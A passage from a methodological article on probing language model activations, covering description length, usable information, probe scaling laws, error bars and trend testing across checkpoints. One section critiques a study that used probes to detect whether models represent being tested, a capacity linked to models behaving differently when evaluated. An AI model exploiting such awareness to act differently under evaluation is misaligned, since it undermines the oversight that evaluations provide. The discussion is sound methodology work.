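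Another of their results, a comparison of trained ELMo with a version whose upper layers had random weights, is weaker evidence than it looks. On part-of-speech tags at layer 1, the trained network had an accuracy of 97.8% and a code length of 192 kilobits, while the random one had 95.7% and 294 kilobits. Although the accuracies look close, the error rates (2.2% and 4.3%) differ by a factor of 1.95, and the code lengths differ by a factor of only 1.53. So the log of the error rate would have separated the networks at least as well here.

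There is a second way to compute description length, the variational code, which charges for the probe's weights directly. It replaces each weight with a probability distribution and minimises

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\Vert\,\alpha) - \mathbb E_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\log_2 p_\theta(y_i\mid h_i).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and $\beta$ is the one fitted to the data. The KL term measures how far $\beta$ has moved from $\alpha$, which is the description length of the probe. The method can also remove unneeded units. It cut the hidden layers to between 33 and 75 units for real tags and between 137 and 481 for random tags. The two codes gave similar results, and the online code is easier to use because it works with an ordinary probe.

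### Usable information

As explained at the start, mutual information can't distinguish checkpoints that all keep the whole input. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version that can. They fix a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and ask how well the best member of the family can do:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\;\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[R](T)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(R\to T) = H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R).$$

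$H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R)$ is the lowest expected log loss that any probe in the family $\mathcal V$ can reach when predicting the target $T$ from the representation $R$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid\varnothing)$ is the lowest it can reach without $R$. The usable information is the second loss minus the first. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. For linear regression with Gaussian noise of fixed variance, it equals $R^2$ times the variance of the target, up to a constant factor for the unit of information.

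Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when a network processes its input. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message and its decrypted text hold the same information for a reader with unlimited computing power, but a reader with limited computing power can use only the decrypted text. A later checkpoint can similarly raise usable information by recoding the prompt. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also describes a conditional version, which counts only the usable information that a representation adds beyond another variable. This version would measure what the layers add beyond the words if that variable were the averaged word embeddings.

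For a balanced yes-or-no property, a probe's usable information is 1 bit minus its log loss in bits. If the probes in the example above have a held-out loss of 0.36 bits after training on all 10,000 labels, the estimate for both models is 0.64 bits of usable information per label. This estimate is a lower bound on average, because a better probe in the same family may exist. Two models with the same usable information can have very different description lengths, because usable information depends only on the loss a probe would reach with unlimited labels, while description length also includes the higher losses from training on fewer labels.

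The loss has to be measured on held-out data. Xu and colleagues' estimator fits the probe and scores it on the same examples, which works if the probe family is simple compared with the number of examples. But a logistic probe with 2,048 inputs can fit 2,000 random labels perfectly, so this estimator would give a full bit of information about unpredictable labels.

They also prove a bound on the estimation error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt D$. For linear regression with weights of length at most 1, the bound is proportional to $(k_x+k_y)^2+\ln 2\pi$, where $k_x$ and $k_y$ are the maximum lengths of the activations and targets. If every activation has an RMS of 1, $k_x$ is $\sqrt d$, and with $k_y = 1$ the bound is about nine times larger for Pythia-12B than for Pythia-70M. The actual error could be much smaller than the bound, but the formula shows that width and activation size affect how well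 one can estimate usable information.

### Confounds that remain

Description length and usable information both use log loss, which falls when a probe becomes more confident in its correct predictions or less confident in its wrong ones, so they can detect improvements that leave accuracy unchanged. But log loss penalises overconfidence heavily. A probe that is 95% accurate and always 95% confident has a log loss of 0.29 bits per label. At the same accuracy but 99.9% confidence, the loss is 0.50 bits. An unpenalised probe on a wide model can easily become overconfident when it has few labels, and its loss on the early blocks may then exceed 1 bit per label.

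The online code therefore needs a well-chosen penalty $\lambda$ in every block. Alice and Bob can set it by cross-validation on the labels already sent, which they both have. A single $\lambda$ for all blocks would favour whichever model it suits.

Belinkov points out that description length still depends on the probe and its dataset. Voita and Titov found the score stable across probe sizes, but all the ELMo layers in their control-task experiment had the same width, so they didn't test whether it stays stable when width changes. In the invented example from the section on capacity, accuracy fell as width grew even with a tuned penalty, and code length would have risen for the same reason.

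These scores remove the need to pick a single number of labelled examples, and description length increases when a probe has to memorise. In theory, an invertible linear map of the activations also leaves the usable information for linear probes unchanged, but with limited labels and a regularisation penalty, the activations' size and anisotropy can still affect the score. The tokenizer, the choice of layer and word-level shortcuts affect these scores as much as they affect accuracy.

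Unequal classes can also inflate the compression. If 90% of the labels are "no", a code that always gives "no" a probability of 90% needs 0.47 bits per label and gets a compression of 2.1 without using the activations. Comparing the code length with the entropy of the labels instead of with 1 bit per label corrects for this.

The choice of score can change the conclusion about model size. In *PolyPythias*, macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over classes, improved with model size on both grammatical and semantic tasks. Code length relative to a baseline code ended at similar values for all model sizes on the grammatical tasks, but 5 to 10 percentage points lower in larger models on the semantic tasks. A reader who saw only macro-F1 could have concluded that larger models also make grammar easier to extract.

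Some evidence links description length to what a model does, but it is only correlational. Belinkov reports that Lovering and colleagues found models tended to make predictions consistent with a property when its description length was short.

### Using the learning curve as a score

The online code adds up the losses along the learning curve, so the total depends on the number of labels in the dataset. Suppose that sending $n$ labels takes $500 + 0.4n$ bits with model A and $1{,}500 + 0.2n$ bits with model B. Model A has the shorter code below 5,000 labels, and model B has the shorter one above that. At 2,000 labels, A takes 1,300 bits and B takes 1,900, while at 10,000 labels, A takes 4,500 and B takes 3,500.

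Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, raise this objection to description length in general. They propose fixing a target loss instead of a dataset size. Their $\varepsilon$ sample complexity is the number of labels a probe needs to reach a loss of $\varepsilon$, and their surplus description length counts only the loss above that target. In the example, a probe on model B reaches a target of 0.3 bits per label, but a probe on model A never does, no matter how many labels it is trained on.

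A fixed target brings back the threshold problem, because the number of labels needed to reach it becomes very large, or infinite, for a model whose best possible loss is close to the target. Another useful measure is the number of labels a model needs to get halfway from chance-level error to its own floor, which is its error with practically unlimited labels. This number and the floor together summarise most of a learning curve.

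### Probe error from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Wu and Wei fitted such curves on a much larger scale than earlier probe studies. They used 20 base models from five families, including seven sizes of Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and six datasets covering truth, sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. For each model and dataset, they trained probes with ten label budgets, from 32 to a million, and three probe seeds. Every dataset had a fixed test set of 36,000 examples.

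Wu and Wei compared two kinds of probe. One, the last-token probe, is a penalised logistic regression on standardised activations. For every seed, they chose among eight penalties, from $10^{-4}$ to $10^3$, and usually five relative depths, from 0.4 to 1.0. In a separate sweep of all the layers in Qwen2.5, error was lowest at relative depths of 0.64 to 0.80 in every size, so the depths they tried cover the best region well. Using the last layer instead would have raised the error by 0.018 to 0.085.

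The other probe, CC++, uses all layers at once. Wu and Wei divided each layer's output by its RMS, joined the outputs into one vector, and trained a linear probe on that vector to score every token. For each seed, they chose the weight decay from three values. They trained the probe for at least 12,000 steps, regardless of the number of labels.

With a million labels on the truth task, the error of the all-layer probe fell from 0.18 in the 0.5B model to 0.056 in the 72B model. Wu and Wei describe the fall as a power law in the number of parameters $N$, in billions:

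$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}, \qquad A = 0.15,\quad \alpha = 0.22 .$$

Doubling the size multiplies the error by 0.86. No model was more than 0.012 from the line, and $R^2$ on the log of the error was 0.94. For other label budgets, they add a second law:

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt N}, \qquad B = 3{,}400 .$$

The error is 0.5 (chance) with no labels and $E(N)$ with unlimited labels. It is halfway between these values at $D_0 = B/\sqrt N$ labels, so a model four times as large needs half as many labels to reach that point. When $D_0$ was fitted separately for each model, it fell from about 8,200 labels at 0.5B to 240 at 72B.

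The label law fits less well than the size law. Its predictions missed by 0.030 (root mean square) over the 70 measurements, compared with 0.017 when every model had its own $D_0$, and the largest miss was 0.115. A miss of 0.030 is more than half of the 72B model's lowest error. Fitting the last-token probe's error also required an extra constant, because that error fell more gradually as labels were added.

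Wu and Wei had to refit both laws for each family and task. Doubling the size multiplied the error by between 0.76 (Qwen3.5) and 0.93 (Ministral-3), and $B$ ranged from 400 to 3,400 across families. The square root is only a rough average for the exponent on $N$ in the label term. When they let that exponent vary, it was 0.51 for Qwen2.5 on the truth task but 0.11 for Ministral-3 and 0.16 for Gemma-4. On the other five tasks in Qwen2.5, it was between 0.12 and 0.40.

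The exponent $\alpha$ also depends on which sizes one compares. Fits on two adjacent Qwen2.5 sizes gave values from −0.08 to 0.57, so the error rose with size for one pair and fell more than twice as steeply for another as it did across the full series. Fits on four adjacent sizes gave a narrower range, from 0.17 to 0.25. Comparing two adjacent sizes therefore gives very weak evidence about a trend, even with a million labels and a large test set.

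Wu and Wei tested the laws by predicting the error of the next larger model in a family. At the largest label budget, 72% of 72 predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error, and over whole learning curves 47% of 702 were. Neighbouring sizes differ little, so assuming no change is a strong baseline. At the largest budget, this baseline had a median relative error of 26%, compared with 19% for the size law.

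The laws also don't carry over from base models to chat models. When fitted on the base versions of Qwen2.5, they overestimated the error for the chat versions in all 56 cases, by 0.084 on average. Which kind of probe is better also depends on the number of labels. On the 72B model, the last-token probe's AUROC was 0.28 higher than the all-layer probe's with 32 labels, and the all-layer probe did better only from about 10,000 labels. A study that used one kind of probe on small models and the other on large ones would confound the difference between probes with the effect of model size.

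### Do wider probes need more labels?

Counting weights suggests that a probe on a wider model should need more labels. These results for Qwen2.5 on the truth task go the other way:

| Size | Hidden width | Layers | Weights, all-layer probe | Half-way point, all-layer | Half-way point, last-token | Labels to reach an error of 0.20, all-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 | 24 | 21,504 | 8,177 | 1,788 | 310,000 |
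| 1.5B | 1,536 | 28 | 43,008 | 2,036 | 395 | 11,000 |
| 3B | 2,048 | 36 | 73,728 | 975 | 127 | 3,100 |
| 7B | 3,584 | 28 | 100,352 | 2,132 | 99 | 6,200 |
| 14B | 5,120 | 48 | 245,760 | 846 | 65 | 2,100 |
| 32B | 5,120 | 64 | 327,680 | 1,356 | 63 | 4,700 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 80 | 655,360 | 243 | 15 | 480 |

The last-token probe has nine times as many weights on the largest model as on the smallest, and the all-layer probe has thirty times as many. Both need far fewer labels to get half-way. The larger model also has further to go, because half-way is an error of about 0.34 for the 0.5B model and 0.28 for the 72B model. (The half-way point of 15 labels is an extrapolation, since the smallest budget was 32.)

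This is consistent with the calculations on capacity, which held the property fixed and spread the variance evenly over all coordinates. In these models, the property probably becomes easier to read as size grows, by enough to offset the probe's extra weights. The result shows that a larger model's probe isn't always at a disadvantage with few labels.

The last column shows how much a fixed target can exaggerate a difference. From the smallest model to the largest, the half-way point of the all-layer probe falls 34-fold, while the number of labels needed for an error of 0.20 falls about 650-fold. Much of the larger drop comes from the 0.5B model, whose error levels off at about 0.18, so its learning curve is almost flat by the time it reaches 0.20.

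It is harder to tell whether the improvement comes from width, depth or training. In an appendix, Wu and Wei test the number of layers as an alternative to the number of parameters. Three pairs of models have equal depth but different sizes, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B with 28 layers each. Over these pairs and the six tasks, the larger model's error with the all-layer probe was about 30% lower on average, as the size law predicts from the parameter counts, so depth alone can't explain the trend.

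Width is a much stronger candidate. Wu and Wei predicted the log of the error for models left out of the fit, using one measure of size at a time. Across the six tasks, the predictions were typically off by 0.216 with parameters, 0.219 with hidden width and 0.295 with layers. On the truth task alone, width did better than parameters (0.156 against 0.187). In Qwen2.5, width grows roughly as $N^{0.44}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so a law in the square root of $N$ is nearly a law in width.

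The 14B and 32B models have the same width but different depths. On the truth task, the half-way point was higher in the 32B model with the all-layer probe (1,356 labels against 846) and about the same with the last-token probe. On the other five tasks, the 32B model reached an error of 0.20 with fewer labels than the 14B model, so extra layers may still help. The half-way points are also uncertain, because Wu and Wei fitted them using the floor from the size law, and the 32B model's measured error lies above that line.

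Training can affect probe error more than model size does. Wu and Wei also ran the last-token probe on checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, which all have the same width and depth. With a million labels, the error on the truth task fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first training stage and 0.105 at the end of the second. The released 7B model had an error of 0.111, and the released 32B model had an error of 0.072. The fall during training was several times larger than the gap between the two released models. Models from the older Qwen1.5 family had higher errors than models of similar size from every other family, which also suggests that training affects the error.

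The study therefore shows that larger released models tend to have more readable activations, but it can't show how much of this trend would remain if all sizes had the same data and training recipe, as in Pythia. Wu and Wei ran no control tasks and computed no code lengths. Their three seeds vary the probe and its training examples, not the language model's training.

### Which scores to report

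For most comparisons of checkpoints or model sizes, the best main result is a learning curve of held-out log loss, with description length as its one-number summary. AUROC or probe error at the largest label budget is worth reporting alongside it because readers can interpret it more easily. Selectivity, which concerns memorisation, and critical noise, which concerns tolerance to noise, are narrower measures and work better as additions than as replacements.

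| Score | What it measures | What it is sensitive to | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of correct answers at one threshold | Ceiling, class balance, threshold, label budget | For a fixed decision rule, far from the ceiling |
| AUROC | How well the probe ranks positives above negatives | Ceiling, label budget | When the threshold may shift between models |
| Probe error on a log scale | Ratios between remaining errors | Label errors and small test sets | Near the ceiling, with a large and clean test set |
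| Onset step | When a score first passes a threshold | Constant offsets, flat curves, checkpoint spacing | With several thresholds, next to the full curve |
| Held-out log loss | Usable information for the chosen probe family | Overconfidence, penalty, label budget | When accuracy is equal or the labels are plentiful |
| Description length | Final loss plus the cost of learning | Dataset size, block schedule, penalty, width | As a summary of a learning curve on a shared dataset |
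| Labels to reach a target | Cost of a required level of performance | How close the target is to the model's floor | When planning a monitor with a known requirement |
| Half-way point and floor | Speed of learning and best attainable error | Shape of the fitted curve, largest label budget | When comparing many sizes over a wide range of labels |

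## Testing whether a difference or trend is real

Any probe score would differ slightly with another set of test sentences or another pretraining run. An error bar helps only if it covers the sources of variation that matter for the claim.

### Which error bars cover what

| Source of variation | What it changes | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | The sentences in the test set | Resample the test items |
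| Training draw | The labelled examples that train the probe | Retrain the probe on fresh samples |
| Probe seed | The probe's initial weights and batch order | Retrain on the same labels with new seeds |
| Pretraining seed | The language model's initial weights and data order | Probe several separately trained language models |

Papers often give a standard deviation "over five seeds" without saying which seeds. If only the probe seed changes, the error bar can be close to zero, because a linear probe trained to convergence ends up with the same weights every time. The spread across cross-validation folds mixes the first two sources and tends to understate the second, because with five folds any two training sets share three quarters of their examples.

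A smooth training curve can also hide variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that every checkpoint on the curve answers the same questions, so the curve's fluctuations don't include the effect of which questions were chosen. Even if one model's curve stays above another's at every step, the order could reverse on an equally good set of questions.

The pretraining seed is the most expensive source to measure. With $S$ pretraining runs, $n$ test items and a true accuracy of $p$, the variance of the average accuracy is roughly

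$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{S} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between runs. Suppose this is 2 points, and a single run scores 80% on 500 items. The items alone give a standard error of 1.8 points, and the two sources together give 2.7. A test set a hundred times larger would lower the total only to 2.0.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT 25 times and proposed a procedure that accounts for variation from both training runs and test items. It draws runs and items at random with replacement, computes the average score, and repeats this many times to estimate how much the average varies. To compare two checkpoints, one should draw whole runs, so that both checkpoints from a run stay together. To compare two model sizes, one should draw runs separately for each size but use the same test items for both.

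Pythia allows this only for models up to 410M parameters, because *PolyPythias* provides ten training runs for each of those sizes. Two of the ten 410M runs had sudden spikes in training loss and unusual accuracy on downstream tasks. A researcher who had only one of those two runs might have attributed its unusual results to model size.

### A paired test

Two probes usually face the same test items, and a test that uses this can detect smaller differences. Suppose that probes on two models get 80% and 83% of 500 shared items right. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of

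$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times 0.20}{500}+\frac{0.83\times 0.17}{500}} = 0.0245,$$

so the difference is $z = 0.03/0.0245 \approx 1.2$ standard errors, well within what chance could produce.

Now suppose that the probes disagree on 55 items, and that the second probe is right on 35 of them and the first on 20. The other 445 items can't show which is better, because both probes are right on them or both are wrong. If neither were better, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, so

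$$z = \frac{35-20}{\sqrt{35+20}} \approx 2.0 .$$

This gives a p-value of 0.04. An exact binomial test gives 0.06, so the evidence is borderline, but much stronger than in the first test. The 95% interval for the difference is about 0.1 to 5.9 points.

The gain occurs because the probes tend to get the same items wrong. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 151 items, and the paired test would also give 1.2.

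For AUROC or log loss, one can resample the items many times, score both models on each resample, and look at the spread of the difference between their scores. If the items come in minimal pairs or share a template, one has to resample whole pairs or groups instead of single items.

Averaging over repeated measurements can also help. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the difference between two models typically has to be 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test, 8 in a paired test, and 2 to 4 in a paired test on predictions averaged over many attempts. The equivalent for probes is to average the results of several probes trained on different samples of labels.

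### Why neighbouring checkpoints aren't independent

To test for a trend, researchers often compute a rank correlation between score and training step. Spearman's $\rho$ is 1 if the score rises at every checkpoint and −1 if it always falls. Its usual p-value treats the checkpoints as independent measurements, but each one starts from the previous one's weights. In *PolyPythias*, the angle between probes at consecutive checkpoints fell to around 20 degrees by the end of training. Any chance drift in the weights carries over to the next checkpoint, so a few small drifts in the same direction look like a trend.

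A random walk, in which each step goes up or down by chance, is an extreme case. Nelson and Kang report in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* that fitting a straight line to a random walk gives an $R^2$ of about 0.44, regardless of the walk's length. With 14 independent points, an $R^2$ of 0.28 would already be significant at the 5% level.

Correlating two drifting curves, such as a probe's score and the model's own accuracy, is just as risky. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, prove that the rank correlation $\rho$ between two unrelated walks doesn't converge to zero as the walks get longer. Its standard deviation stays near 0.47. With 2,000 points, the usual 5% test was significant for about 94% of their simulated pairs, whereas a correct test would have required a correlation of about 0.81. Shuffling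 the individual points to get a p-value doesn't fix this, because it destroys the dependence between successive points that causes the problem.

Probe scores aren't pure random walks, because they can't exceed 100% and part of their variation is independent noise at each checkpoint. These results therefore show how badly the usual test can fail, but they don't give a threshold for probes.

The best solution is to treat each pretraining run as one observation. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026), for example, computes a correlation within each run and then averages over runs. Another option is to count the runs in which the score rises. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, six rises out of six would have a p-value of 0.03, and ten out of ten would have a p-value of 0.002.

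A circular-shift test compares two curves without shuffling their points. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) uses one to test whether the accuracy curve of a perturbed training run still follows that of a reference run. After removing a straight-line trend, the test shifts the perturbed curve along the other by random amounts, wrapping the end around to the start, and recomputes the correlation. It could also compare two curves from a single run, such as a probe's score and the model's own accuracy. The test mostly preserves the smoothness of each curve, but it needs many checkpoints. With 14 checkpoints, only 14 alignments are possible, so the p-value can't go below 1/14, or about 0.07.

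When there is only one training run with few checkpoints, the sound option is a paired test between an early and a late checkpoint, both chosen in advance. This test can show that the score rose in that run, but not that it would rise in another run.

### The in-context-state study

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, the source of the opening example, uses rank correlations for many of its trends. In the Pythia experiments, each trial assigns a one-token task to each of six entities, adds distracting text, and then queries one entity's task. The probe reads the residual stream at the last token. The pairings are random on every trial, so the entity's name alone does not predict its task.

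The tasks come from a pool of 25, so a random guess is right 4% of the time. A probe that could identify only which six tasks were in the prompt would be right one time in six, or 16.7%. The paper rightly uses 16.7% as its baseline, because an accuracy of 15% is almost four times the random-guess rate but still below what such a probe would achieve.

| Model | Checkpoints | Rank correlation with step | p-value |
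|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 9 | −0.24 | Not significant |
| Pythia-410M | 10 | 0.47 | Not significant |
| Pythia-1B | 14 | 0.89 | Below 0.05 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 7 | 1.00 | 0.0004 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 7 | 0.96 | Below 0.05 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 14 | 0.85 | 0.00008 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 6 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 17 | 0.68 | 0.003 |

The p-values come from exact permutation tests, which compare the observed correlation with the correlations for every possible ordering of the scores. Seven scores can be ordered in 5,040 ways. Only two of these orderings, one that rises at every checkpoint and one that falls at every checkpoint, give a correlation as extreme as the one for Pythia-1.4B. Its p-value is therefore 2/5,040, the lowest possible with seven checkpoints. The p-values are exact only if every ordering is equally likely when there is no trend, and dependence between neighbouring checkpoints breaks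 that assumption.

Probing more checkpoints also lowers the p-value, even though it adds no runs. OLMo-2-1B has a weaker correlation than Pythia-1.4B but a smaller p-value, because it has twice as many checkpoints. If someone probed all 154 checkpoints of a Pythia run, a correlation of 0.16 would be significant at the 5% level. OLMo-2-13B's correlation of 0.68 gives an $R^2$ of 0.46, about the average for Nelson and Kang's random walks with no trend. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of a trend, although probe accuracy was above the baseline at eight of the nine late checkpoints.

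The evidence is much better for the three larger Pythia models, because their accuracy ended between 65% and 71%, against a baseline of 16.7%. Even a test set of only 250 trials would have a standard error of 3 points, so chance in the test items can't explain a rise that large. Other pretraining runs might still behave differently.

Rank correlations also ignore how much scores change. The value of 0.47 for Pythia-410M reflects only the order of the scores, and accuracy in both of the smaller models ended at or below the baseline. A significant trend in one model and a non-significant trend in another don't show that the trends differ. In a second implementation in the same paper, the gap between probe accuracy and the model's own accuracy grew by 0.179 with each tenfold increase in training steps in Pythia-1.4B (95% interval 0.126 to 0.279) and by 0.058 in Pythia-410M (−0.051 to 0.143).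 Only the first interval excludes zero, but if the two estimates are independent and roughly normal, they differ by about 1.9 standard errors, which is borderline evidence of a difference.

For another of its comparisons, the paper notes that the interval reflects variation in the test trials but not in training seeds or prompt templates. Every interval should come with a note like this.

### Trends over a few model sizes

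Trends across model sizes are usually based on even fewer points. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports a power law over 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The study used probes to detect whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from ordinary use.

They trained difference-of-means probes on 203 contrasting prompts and tested them on 400 prompts from another dataset. Each model's score is the distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at its best layer. They chose that layer using the test prompts, which favours deeper models because they have more layers to choose from. Taking the distance also ignores the probe's direction. An AUROC of 0.3 counts the same as 0.7, although it means the probe tends to rank the new prompts the wrong way round. A distance also can't be negative,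 so noise pushes the average up. If the 400 prompts were evenly split between the two classes, a useless probe would score about 0.02 on average at a single layer, and more at the best of many layers.

The paper names only ten models in the four families: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Llama 3.1 and Phi-3, and one GPT-OSS model. An exponent fitted to two sizes is unreliable, so only Gemma has enough sizes to test for a power law within a family. But the largest Gemma, with 27 billion parameters, didn't follow the trend.

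Chaudhary and colleagues also removed the Qwen models from the main analysis. Small Qwen models scored unusually high, and scores didn't rise with size as expected. Earlier reports that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks in training are a plausible reason to exclude them, and an appendix shows their results. Still, dropping a family that doesn't fit the trend makes the trend look more regular than it was in the full data. The main result should be reported with and without Qwen.

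The study compared layers by relative depth and tried three chat templates on GPT-OSS-20B. The template changed the AUROC substantially, so it could affect the ranking of models, but the researchers didn't repeat this check on the other models. They report no untrained or text-only baselines and no control for hidden width.

Prompt format is another possible confound. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from chat requests. The probe labelled 94.5% of chat requests as tests when they were rewritten in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, and it labelled none of the conversational test prompts as tests. Training on all four combinations of format and context reduced the first error rate to 7.2% and the second to zero. However, the four groups of prompts came from different sources,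 and the prompts used to evaluate the new probe came from the same groups, so it may partly have learned to recognise the datasets.

Chaudhary and colleagues used different training prompts, so these error rates don't apply to their study. But larger models might also represent prompt format more clearly, which could produce a size trend without any change in how they represent being tested. Running all four combinations at every size, with some sources held out, would help separate these two explanations.

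### Does behaviour confirm a probe trend?

One check is whether models with better probe scores also do better on behavioural tests. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this for grammar in 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Its main probe is trained to recover a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The probe learns a linear map that makes distances between activations match distances in the tree, and its score is the share of links it recovers. The behavioural test was BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

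Across the 32 models, the probe score didn't significantly predict BLiMP accuracy ($p = 0.117$, adjusted $R^2 = 0.049$). The score was significantly related to only one of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement between words such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to.

Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to predict the distance between two words in GloVe, a set of word vectors that don't depend on context. This probe shouldn't have much to do with grammar, yet it significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. Adding it to the main probe barely changed the overall fit, with an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.051. Adding it to another syntax probe, which predicts the word that each word depends on, raised adjusted $R^2$ from −0.033 to 0.091. The syntax probes therefore had no clear advantage over the control.

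The conclusion that probe scores don't predict behaviour at all is too strong. The overall result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.08 to 0.57, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Even this interval is too narrow, because the models include several sizes from the same families.

Comparing results on individual sentences gives stronger evidence. For four difficult sets of pairs, the researchers checked whether the probe found the relevant link and whether the model got the pair right. In three of the sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong only 40% to 60% of the time in most models. If a probe is right on 70% of items and a model on 60%, and their errors are unrelated, their results will match on 54% of items, so the observed rates are about what one would expect by chance.

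Behaviour can therefore support a probe trend, but a correlation between two rising curves isn't enough. Almost everything improves during training, including scores that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Three checks are more informative:

- Whether a control probe follows the behaviour equally well.
- Whether the probe and the model succeed on the same items more often than their separate accuracies imply.
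- Whether the two curves still move together within each run after removing the overall trend from both.

The last check can mislead, because removing a straight-line trend from a random walk leaves artificial cycles, as Nelson and Kang found. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* therefore also tries quadratic and logarithmic trends.

Poor task performance doesn't refute a probe trend either. In the second implementation of the in-context-state study, the probe recovered the right binding on 95% of the trials that the final Pythia-1.4B model got wrong.

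### A robustness grid

Some trends hold up across every test item and seed but depend on a choice in the analysis. One way to check for this is to repeat the comparison under every reasonable combination of how to scale the activations, how many dimensions to keep, how to pick the layer, how to set the penalty, and which score to use. With two options for each, there are 32 comparisons. Most can reuse the same saved activations, so they usually require little extra computation.

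The grid below uses invented numbers to show a large model's accuracy minus a small model's, in points, for a study that used only one score. Each difference has a 95% interval of about ±3 points. PCA keeps 256 components.

| Scaling | Penalty | Best layer, full width | Best layer, PCA | Half depth, full width | Half depth, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed | +7 | +6 | +8 | +6 |
| None | Tuned | +1 | 0 | +2 | −1 |
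| One scalar | Fixed | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| One scalar | Tuned | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

The large model leads by 6 to 8 points in the first row, and the differences in all other rows are within the margin of error. Summarizing the results as a lead in 10 of the 16 cells, or as an average lead of 1.9 points, would hide this pattern.

The choice of layer and the number of dimensions hardly matter, but either scaling the activations or tuning the penalty removes the lead. This suggests that the small model has smaller activations and that the fixed penalty is too strong for them. If the activation RMS were 0.2 in the small model and 1.5 in the large one, the same penalty would be about 56 times stronger for the small model. To test this explanation, one can multiply the small model's activations by 7.5 and repeat the comparison in the first row. If the lead disappears, it came from the difference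 in activation size.

With scaled activations or a tuned penalty, the large model does slightly better at full width than after PCA. It may have a real lead of about a point in low-variance directions, but detecting a lead that small would take roughly nine times as many test items.

The cells share the same models and test items, so 16 agreeing cells aren't 16 independent replications, and the fraction that agree isn't a p-value. The grid shows only whether the result depends on the choice of analysis. As with the choice of layer, researchers should pick the main analysis before filling in the grid.

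### What to report

- The models, checkpoints, token positions and layer rule, and whether the researchers chose them before seeing any test scores.
- The number of labels, the scaling method and the penalties tried for each model.
- Every model's score and baselines, not just the differences between models.
- The source of variation behind each error bar, with the number of test items and pretraining runs.
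- A paired interval for every difference on shared test items.
- The size of any trend and the number of separate runs that show it, instead of a p-value that counts checkpoints as independent.
- Every model or checkpoint left out, the reason, and the result with it included.
- The full robustness grid, with the main analysis marked and the number of cells in which the ordering holds.
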